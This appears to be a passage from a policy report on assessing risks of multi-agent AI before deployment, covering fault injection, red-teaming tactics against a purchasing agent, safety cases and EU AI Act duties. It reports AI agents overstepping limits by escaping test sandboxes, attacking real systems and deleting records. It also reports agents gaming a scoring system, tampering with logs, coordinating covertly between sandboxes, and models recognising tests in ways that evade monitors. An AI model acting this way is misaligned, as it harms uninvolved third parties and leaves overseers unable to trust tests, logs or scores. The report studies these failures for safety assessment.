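Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the rest of the system responds. Netflix popularised a version of it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down parts of the company's service at random. *MA-Mesh* (2026) does something similar with agents by stopping one in the middle of a task or corrupting its instructions or its inputs and outputs, separately or in combination.

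In multi-agent systems, the handoffs between agents deserve particular attention. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages in transit between agents so that they could drop, delay, duplicate or alter them without changing the agents themselves. They did this at three points: requests for action, observations returning from tools, and evidence sent to an agent that checks or decides. The study covered more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks.

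Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The researchers caused every fault, so this rate doesn't show how often real systems fail. The more useful result is that 20.7% of failures with complete detection records produced no immediate failure signal. For messages that arrived with some content missing, the figure was 76.2%. If a limit update arrived without the new amount, the error could easily go unnoticed.

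The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the model. Under these faults, a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, a sequence 3.3% and a hierarchy 3.2%. In matched comparisons, 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs succeeded after a switch to the flat arrangement, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% after a switch of language model. The flat arrangement did better mainly because agents could still get the evidence they needed by another route. The purchasing company might therefore gain more from a second check on the limit than from a better model. That check must get the limit directly from the access-management system, because an agent that has the limit wrong would pass on its mistake.

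By this stage the company's developers have changed the agent so that it rereads the limit before accepting an offer. The team now delays the limit update, removes the amount from it, and takes the access-management system offline. The last test exposes a new fault, because the agent falls back on the $20,000 limit still in its memory when the system does not respond. The developers add a rule that blocks any purchase without a confirmed limit, and they put it in ordinary software outside the language model so that a supplier's arguments cannot change it.

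The team then repeats the test with 1,000 negotiations in which the limit falls, and the agent never overspends, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The company applies a safety factor of five and plans for a rate of 1.5%. At 20 cuts a year, that is about one unauthorised purchase every three years.

The choice of faults affects how useful such a test is. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) used incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools to make its faults realistic. It also varied whether a fault was permanent, temporary or intermittent. Good records help testers separate a deliberate fault from its consequences. For example, the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a message from a planning agent to a coding agent and mark the delay in the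 log.

### Attacking the system

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail. SEI (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reports that red teamers of generative AI often attack the model instead of the whole system and often do not connect their findings to real-world harm. Getting the purchasing agent to say something rude, for example, reveals very little. The company's testers should have a concrete goal from the hazard list, such as making the company owe more than its limit.

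The testers play a supplier's agent. They claim that the manager has already approved a higher price, and they suggest finishing the deal on another messaging service, where the company's checks might not apply. Both tactics fail. Then they offer the servers in two lots at $7,000 each. Each order is under the limit, so both go through and the company spends $14,000. The earlier tests missed this because they checked each order separately.

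The team should also test the human reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad cases to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The company's reviewers catch 18 of 20 bad orders in a quiet week but only 11 of 20 at the workload it expects after launch. Sending them every order would make the system look safer than it is, so the company decides to send them only the larger ones.

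Because developers have deadlines to meet, Reid and colleagues recommend that red teams work independently of them, or at least be rewarded for finding real problems.

### Testing with other organisations' agents

A company could use these tests on the whole system if it ran every agent. On a marketplace, it can test only its own agents and has to guess how the suppliers' agents will behave.

Joint testing would reduce the guesswork. The marketplace would provide a sandbox, and each company would enter the agent it plans to use and share the results. The company could then cut its limit during a negotiation with a real supplier's agent. It might learn that its own agent treats "accepted" as provisional until the manager confirms, while the supplier's agent treats it as an instruction to ship. Like the misunderstanding over the "stable" substation, this mismatch would be hard to find by testing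 either agent alone.

The marketplace probably has to make participation a condition of use, since companies with careless agents have the least reason to volunteer. Companies may also worry about exposing their bargaining strategies, so the marketplace could share outcomes and message logs but not prompts.

On the open internet nobody can organise such a test, so the company has to build plausible counterparties itself, such as copies of its own agent, agents based on other models, badly made agents and hostile ones. It should keep the results for each group separate, because an average depends on the mix of counterparties, which nobody knows. For example, the purchasing agent might never pay for nonexistent goods when it deals with cooperative sellers but do so in 8% of negotiations with hostile ones. If hostile sellers make up 1% of the simulation, the average failure rate is only 0.08%,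 but real fraudsters would seek the agent out. Reid and colleagues also advise testing against a capable adversary in this setting.

### Assessing the impact on other people

The impact assessment has to include harm from an agent that works as intended. The purchasing agent affects suppliers' sales staff, the company's own buyers, and small suppliers that have no agent and answer messages during office hours. A supplier that ships servers in good faith and then waits months for a dispute to end is also worse off.

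The 2025 Gradient report recommends considering effects on individuals, organisations and society, but it leaves each deployer to assess them and refers readers to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for AI impact assessments. The report does not set out a procedure for consulting the people affected, so a deployer has to find one elsewhere. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in 2022 that developers seeking access to a National Health Service collection of medical images should first discuss their project's possible effects with a panel of patients.

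The purchasing company could do something similar on a smaller scale. It would describe the planned agent in plain language while it can still change the design, then interview a dozen suppliers, including some that have stopped selling to it. Suppliers that depend on the company's orders may not want to criticise it, so an outside interviewer would collect the answers and remove the names. The company would also talk to its own buyers, whose jobs will change, and then publish what it heard and what it changed.

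These interviews reveal a problem that the technical tests missed and that isn't a failure from the company's point of view. The agent often gives suppliers only ten minutes to respond to a counteroffer, so small firms without agents lose orders to suppliers whose agents answer in time.

Some harms are too small to notice in one deployment but large in total. Suppose purchasing agents bargain 2% more off the price than human buyers do. On a $10,000 order, the supplier loses $200, which no buyer would treat as serious in its assessment. A supplier with 100 such orders a year and a 5% profit margin has sales of $1 million and a profit of $50,000. If all its customers adopt agents, it loses $20,000, or 40% of its profit.

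An assessor has to find this by starting from the affected group and adding up the effects of every deployment on it, much as an environmental assessor might study a river that many factories use. The assessor estimates the effect per transaction, multiplies it by the number of transactions across all deployers, and repeats the calculation for plausible levels of future adoption. The $20,000 is also a gain for the buyers, so the assessor has to consider who bears the loss as well as the net total.

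When agents react to each other, an assessor can't predict their combined effect by adding up their individual effects. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents switch to whichever seller has just cut its price. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, and the agents all move to the next one. Twice as many agents could cause much more than twice the disruption. An assessor would need to simulate the market with more and more agents and look for the point at which it becomes unstable.

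A single buyer lacks the data for either calculation. The marketplace has more of it, and a regulator could ask several marketplaces for theirs. Reid and colleagues exclude gradual effects on society from their scope, and they note that companies give little weight to losses such as the dignity of work when they consider risk. There seems to be no established method for adding up such harms across multi-agent AI systems.

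### Choosing controls and making the decision

The company now has a list of findings, and it cannot fix all of them alone:

| Finding | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads its limit once | Read it again immediately before accepting | Company |
| The agent uses an old limit when the system is offline | Block any purchase without a confirmed limit | Company |
| A supplier splits one order into two | Apply the limit to the whole request | Company |
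| Reviewers miss bad orders when busy | Review only orders above $5,000 | Company |
| The manager cuts the limit just after acceptance | Allow cancellation for 24 hours | Marketplace |
| The agents disagree about what "accepted" means | Define the term and have both sides confirm the deal | Marketplace and suppliers |
| Small suppliers miss short deadlines | Give them one working day and a human contact | Company |
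| Many buyers squeeze the same suppliers | Monitor effects across the market | Marketplace or regulator |

The cancellation period makes deals less certain for suppliers, so they may charge more, and longer deadlines slow down purchasing. The company decides to deploy the agent only on this marketplace, with a limit of $10,000 per request, once the marketplace has agreed to the cancellation period. It keeps the agent off the open internet because of the 8% failure rate against hostile sellers. A named executive accepts the remaining risk of about one unauthorised purchase every three years. The company has not solved the squeeze on suppliers, but it records the problem and passes its figures to the marketplace.

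Assessors can bring their reasoning together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain them from a system's early development until its retirement.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a detailed example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Below it are narrower claims, the conditions each step of the argument depends on, the evidence, and "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine a claim. The conclusion is only that someone could make a convincing case for deployment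 once the planned controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is ready to deploy.

The purchasing company can support a much weaker claim. It expects five limit cuts in three months and plans for a 1.5% failure rate, which gives a risk of about 7.5%. Its 1,000 clean runs therefore support a claim of "less than 1 in 10 over three months" for this hazard. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 750,000 clean runs to reach 1 in 10,000. To make a claim that strong, the company would do better to rely on the purchase-blocking rule, if the rule is simple enough for engineers to verify directly. One defeater would be finding that the agent can place orders by a route that bypasses the rule.

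### When to repeat the assessment

Safety cases traditionally assume that a system has clear boundaries and a stable design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents have neither, because their risks can change with fine-tuning, added software or a new setting. The company therefore lists the changes that will lead it to reopen its assessment: a new model or prompt, a new tool, different marketplace rules, a serious incident, or a marked rise in the share of suppliers that use agents.

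It also sets a six-month limit, because the market can change even if the agent doesn't. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that is tested alongside a handful of other agents and passes, but six months later is competing with dozens for scarce places. They recommend regularly updating the simulated environment and comparing the agent with its own past behaviour. The company can make that comparison by running the same 50 negotiations every month. If those results hold steady while real prices get worse, the cause is probably a change in the market rather than in the agent.

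### Which methods are already in use

Researchers have tried several of these methods on working multi-agent systems, mostly in laboratories. Companies may do more in private, but the table covers only published work.

| Method | Use so far |
|---|---|
| STPA | Established in aviation. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a generic AI company, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using it to write rules for agents' tools |
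| Simulation | Researchers have run real models in artificial markets, including the pricing and marketplace experiments by Fish and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues |
| Fault injection | Zhou and colleagues and *MA-Mesh* used it on research systems. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers 275 records from five multi-agent systems for testing fault detectors |
| Adversarial testing | Used on real agents. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to accept messages from an attacker's bot |
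| Joint testing between organisations | Early projects only. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* was still calling for sandboxes that test agents against other systems |
| Safety case | Established in the nuclear industry. The RobotCorp case is a trial of the method for one coding agent |
| Cumulative impact assessment | Familiar from environmental planning, but still only an idea for multi-agent AI |

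## How far can tests before deployment be trusted?

A test shows how particular agents behaved in a particular setting. To rely on the result after launch, a deployer has to assume that real use will be similar and that the test was long enough to reveal rare but serious failures. Both assumptions are often weak for multi-agent systems. Some tests in 2026 also did damage when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into unrelated computer systems.

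### How much a clean record can prove

By the 3/n rule, the purchasing company's 1,000 negotiations without a failure gave it a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. It would need 30,000 such runs to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a company that cuts its spending limit 20 times a year would almost never see a failure, but a platform with a million runs a day could see 100 every day.

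This rule understates the testing needed if the runs are not independent or if some failures go unnoticed. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 300 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario. The tester then has closer to 100 independent observations, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 3%. If instead the runs are independent but a fifth of failures leave no sign, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues found when they tampered with messages between agents, the tester needs 37,500 runs with no visible failure to support the original bound.

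Sometimes a person has to judge each result. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can check software, so errors show up quickly, while a qualified practitioner has to check legal work. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 results would need 5,000 hours.

### Combinations and unknown counterparties

Twenty types of agent on a marketplace form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 30,000 runs each, the pairs would take 5.7 million runs and the groups of three 34.2 million. These totals leave out two agents of the same type, the combination that kept prices high in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. A tester can skip combinations that seem unlikely to matter, but the result then depends partly on that judgement.

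In an open environment, nobody knows how many types of counterparty an agent might meet. Suppose the types a company has tested account for 95% of its agent's dealings, and 30,000 runs without a failure bound the failure rate there at 1 in 10,000. The company has no bound for the other 5%, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 5%. Another million runs against the tested types would hardly change that figure. The company would do better to identify the untested types or stop its agent from dealing with them.

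### Tests that reached real systems

Most of the serious incidents that became public in 2026 happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack.

In May 2026, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, suspended new registrations because of apparently malicious activity. Four months later, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers believe OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the incident as a case of models escaping a test.

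The attack in July was much larger and hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had put its agents in separate sandboxes and meant them to have no contact, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days spent at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

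Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

Accounts differ on how many agents took part in the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) gives roughly 700, while Wright's *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (2026) attributes the hack to all 1,200. The most likely explanation is that 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

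OpenAI promised changes to its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) approved of these steps but found that OpenAI's own report contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

Google disclosed its case in September. According to Soares, a Gemini model taking a hacking test broke into three real companies' systems. It had looked up information on the internet and guessed logins that it treated as part of the exercise.

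Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In each, a single agent was working on an exercise that an outside partner had built. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

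| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
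| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, although Carmi Levy, a technology commentator whom Wright quotes, called agents' behaviour so far "fairly benign" and said no data had been lost.

Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 96% chance of finding none of the six. The rate may be much higher among runs that actually had internet access.

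The UK's AI Security Institute saw a far higher rate with Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, but it no longer does so by default. Even if none of the 43 runs had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as about 7%.

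Anthropic's agents also misbehaved in milder ways, both in tests and in ordinary internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a fee to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

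According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had already added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It had also set conditions for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

### Situations that nobody tried

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. A simple configuration error created one. Repeating the existing tests a million times would not have revealed the problem, because the 3/n rule covers only the kinds of situation that the tester samples. The tester cannot list every kind of situation a general-purpose agent might face, so some of the agent's behaviour stays untested unless the deployer narrows its job.

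Testers also tend to use counterparties that don't adapt, such as a supplier's agent that follows a script. Real suppliers learn, and if their agents discover that the purchasing agent concedes shortly before a deadline, they will start to stall. The company's 1,000 clean negotiations are then poor evidence about the next 1,000. Letting the simulated suppliers learn too would make the test better, but they would learn only what works in the simulation.

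The agents under test can also adapt. A tester who counts 1,200 separate runs assumes that events in one sandbox don't affect the others. At OpenAI, agents passed a cheat from one sandbox to another, so one discovery could change hundreds of results. The agents were also working on the scoring system, and scores are unreliable if the agents can alter them.

A test result may no longer hold after the model changes. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so roughly 30% of the time. These updates lowered the rate, but a deployer could not have known that without rerunning the test, and the next update might raise it.

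Retesting after every update soon requires a very large number of runs. If each of a system's five agents changes once a month, the system goes through 60 versions a year, and testing each version 30,000 times takes 1.8 million runs. A deployer will probably run a few hundred checks after each update instead, which is enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. Changes to the links between agents also need testing. If a marketplace starts to quote prices without tax, the purchasing agent can overspend even though nobody has changed it.

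### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, and these can be as ordinary as an invented company name or a customer who never gets tired. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

A test is much less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean runs, only 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the platform with a million runs a day could have 1,000 daily failures instead of 100. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will help. Testers usually don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't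 correct for it.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test, which can be worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. In July Anthropic largely accepted these statements and concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it had changed its mind by September.

Anthropic's researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence in front of the model. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards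 conclusions that let it continue the task.

This problem affects monitoring as well as testing. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Restarting real transcripts is one of the better ways around the problem of models recognizing tests, because most of the material is authentic. But it can be used only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic is also cautious about its 30% figure for the newer models, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

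### What outside reviewers could confirm

A developer that designs and runs its own tests and interprets the results may be too easily convinced by them. An outside reviewer can at least check whether the conclusions follow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section they reviewed covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

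Anthropic's report had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was the same, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

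That conclusion is reassuring but short-lived, because limited capability stops protecting people once the models improve. The risk report acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

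METR had much more access for two reviews in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

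More access would not solve every problem with testing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing and verification because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

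All of this concerned a single developer that had written down its claims. On a marketplace with agents from hundreds of companies, a reviewer would first have to find out which companies had written a risk report at all.

### Are some agents too dangerous to test?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, argues that some agents should not reach testing. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which rank plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. An agent trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to prevent people from withholding it. If the agent is capable enough, the most effective way to do that may be to take control away from them.

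A developer who wants to test for this faces a dilemma. If the agent can tell that it is in a test with no real opportunity to take control, its best plan is to behave well, and the developer learns nothing. If the opportunity is real, the test could cause the catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

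The incidents of 2026 lend this some support. The ExploitGym agents pursued the score instead of solving the exercise, which is a small-scale version of the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predict. The tests also endangered people who had no part in them. But they revealed faults that Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks had missed, and Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. It therefore seems possible to test current models usefully without causing a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence about much more capable agents, which might escape a properly built sandbox.

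The main alternative to a ban is to release agents gradually, monitor them and keep reassessing. Reid and colleagues' four stages of testing follow this approach. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of each model once at its public release. This can cover agents that a company uses internally for months before customers see them.

When failures are tolerable, gradual release can reveal a rare fault before it causes many failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would fail about 100 times on its first day if released at a million runs a day. A pilot of 1,000 runs a day would produce three failures on average over 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. The developer could then fix the fault before expanding. The pilot also exposes the system to real counterparties and to situations that no tester thought of.

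However, somebody has to notice the failure. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. A platform with 100 failures a day would have had about 21,000 failures in those seven months. Early warnings can also go unused. The report linking OpenAI's agents to RubyGems came out in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Gradual release also depends on small failures happening before large ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a purchasing agent, because the company can lose $4,000, learn from it and carry on. It is much less reasonable for an agent whose first failure could do irreversible harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators says the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Cohen and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because nobody can learn from a failure that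 leaves no chance to correct it.

Their own proposal is hard to put into practice because someone must decide which agents are too capable before anyone builds them. Regulators could extrapolate from weaker models, but that works badly if capabilities jump. They could restrict computing power and other resources, but that would also block some harmless systems. Limiting each agent's capabilities might not be enough either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved together what none of them could have achieved alone, so regulators would have to judge the capabilities of groups, including those the developer never meant to create.

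## What do current laws and official guidance require?

Several governments now require some developers or users of AI to assess its risks before deployment. None of the laws described below clearly makes anyone responsible for assessing a group of agents that belong to different organisations. The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American states mostly regulate the largest developers. Several governments have published non-binding advice about interacting agents.

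### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most systems according to their use. It bans some practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring. Most duties to assess a system apply only if it is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act imposes few duties on other systems, although it generally requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI.

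The Act does not define "agent". The blogger adamleonsmith explains in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent counts as an AI system like any other. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, uses the term "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that outside assessors are qualified to examine. The list creates no duties for people who build or use agents.

Many agents therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, no matter how independently they act. Agents that buy servers or set prices for shoes, for example, are not high-risk. Even the insurer's claims pipeline probably falls outside the rules, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims. The insurer might still need a data protection impact assessment. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for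 the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren warns that such lower-risk agents could together create risks that no provider has to assess.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one high-risk system, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into five harmless-looking parts. The law firm Freshfields notes a narrow exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected a final version of the guidelines by the end of the year.

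### What the high-risk rules require

Suppose a city council wants to use agents to recruit staff. One agent summarises applications, another interviews candidates by chat, and a third ranks them. A software company assembles the system from three suppliers' agents and sells it under its own name. The company is then the provider, and the council is the deployer.

Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The company has to:

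1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the council uses the system as intended;
2. estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse;
3. add risks that come to light after the launch;
4. adopt measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

The company must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so the company must choose and defend one. Article 9 covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving the council better information. That limit matters for interaction failures because a company may foresee a harmful market-wide pattern but be unable to prevent it through design.

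Other articles address interaction more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. Article 72 requires the provider to analyse such interactions after launch, where relevant. These provisions give a regulator grounds to ask about other people's agents, but they don't specify how many of those agents to test with or what results would be good enough.

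The provider must then complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. For recruitment and most other Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system and paperwork, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body is involved for some biometric systems and for products that already require one under other laws. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This rule is hard to apply to agents that learn from experience, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the paper discussed in adamleonsmith's post, describes the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as unsettled.

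Providers who follow official European standards are presumed to comply, but most of those standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The Commission estimates a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

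Article 27 requires the council itself to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment must cover how, for how long and how often the council will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how candidates can complain. The council must then send the results to the national authority and update them when circumstances change.

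Article 27 requires this assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. A private employer with the same system would not need one. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that deployers will have to use the final version, and that comments are open until 15 January 2027.

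### Duties for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models from theft and tampering and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

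Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to writing a framework for managing systemic risk, assessing each model against it, giving the AI Office a report before release, and deciding who inside the company is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signing is voluntary, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, unlike following an official standard.

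The Code covers interaction between agents more explicitly than the Act does. Nugteren notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies providers should evaluate, and interaction with other AI systems among the relevant capabilities. It also mentions techniques for safe ecosystems of agents as a possible safeguard.

The evaluations still cover one model at a time. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The experiment was about an adversary who deliberately combines models, so 43% is not a rate to expect from ordinary use. But it shows that a provider could evaluate its own model properly and still miss what someone could do by combining it with a competitor's.

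It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing, as OpenAI's were when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, while signatories to the Code are expected to manage risk throughout a model's life. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was legally reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement.

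### Dates and fines

The original high-risk deadline was 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed it, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency towards users, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
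| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The final row matters because the high-risk rules do not automatically apply to systems already on the market. If a private employer's recruitment system went on sale in November 2027, the rules would apply only after a significant change to its design. The council would have until August 2030 to make its use of the same system comply. But suppliers often update their agents, so many older systems may quickly lose this exemption.

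The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a large company the higher of the two figures applies, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching Article 9. For a small company the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000 for the same breach. The amendment extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies for breaches in the second and third rows, but not to the separate fines for providers of general-purpose models.

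The Act's list of breaches that can lead to the €15 million or 3% fine includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment. Each country therefore has to decide the penalty for a council that skips the assessment. The AI Office can fine operators for breaching any applicable provision, but it supervises deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same corporate group as the provider. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys an order.

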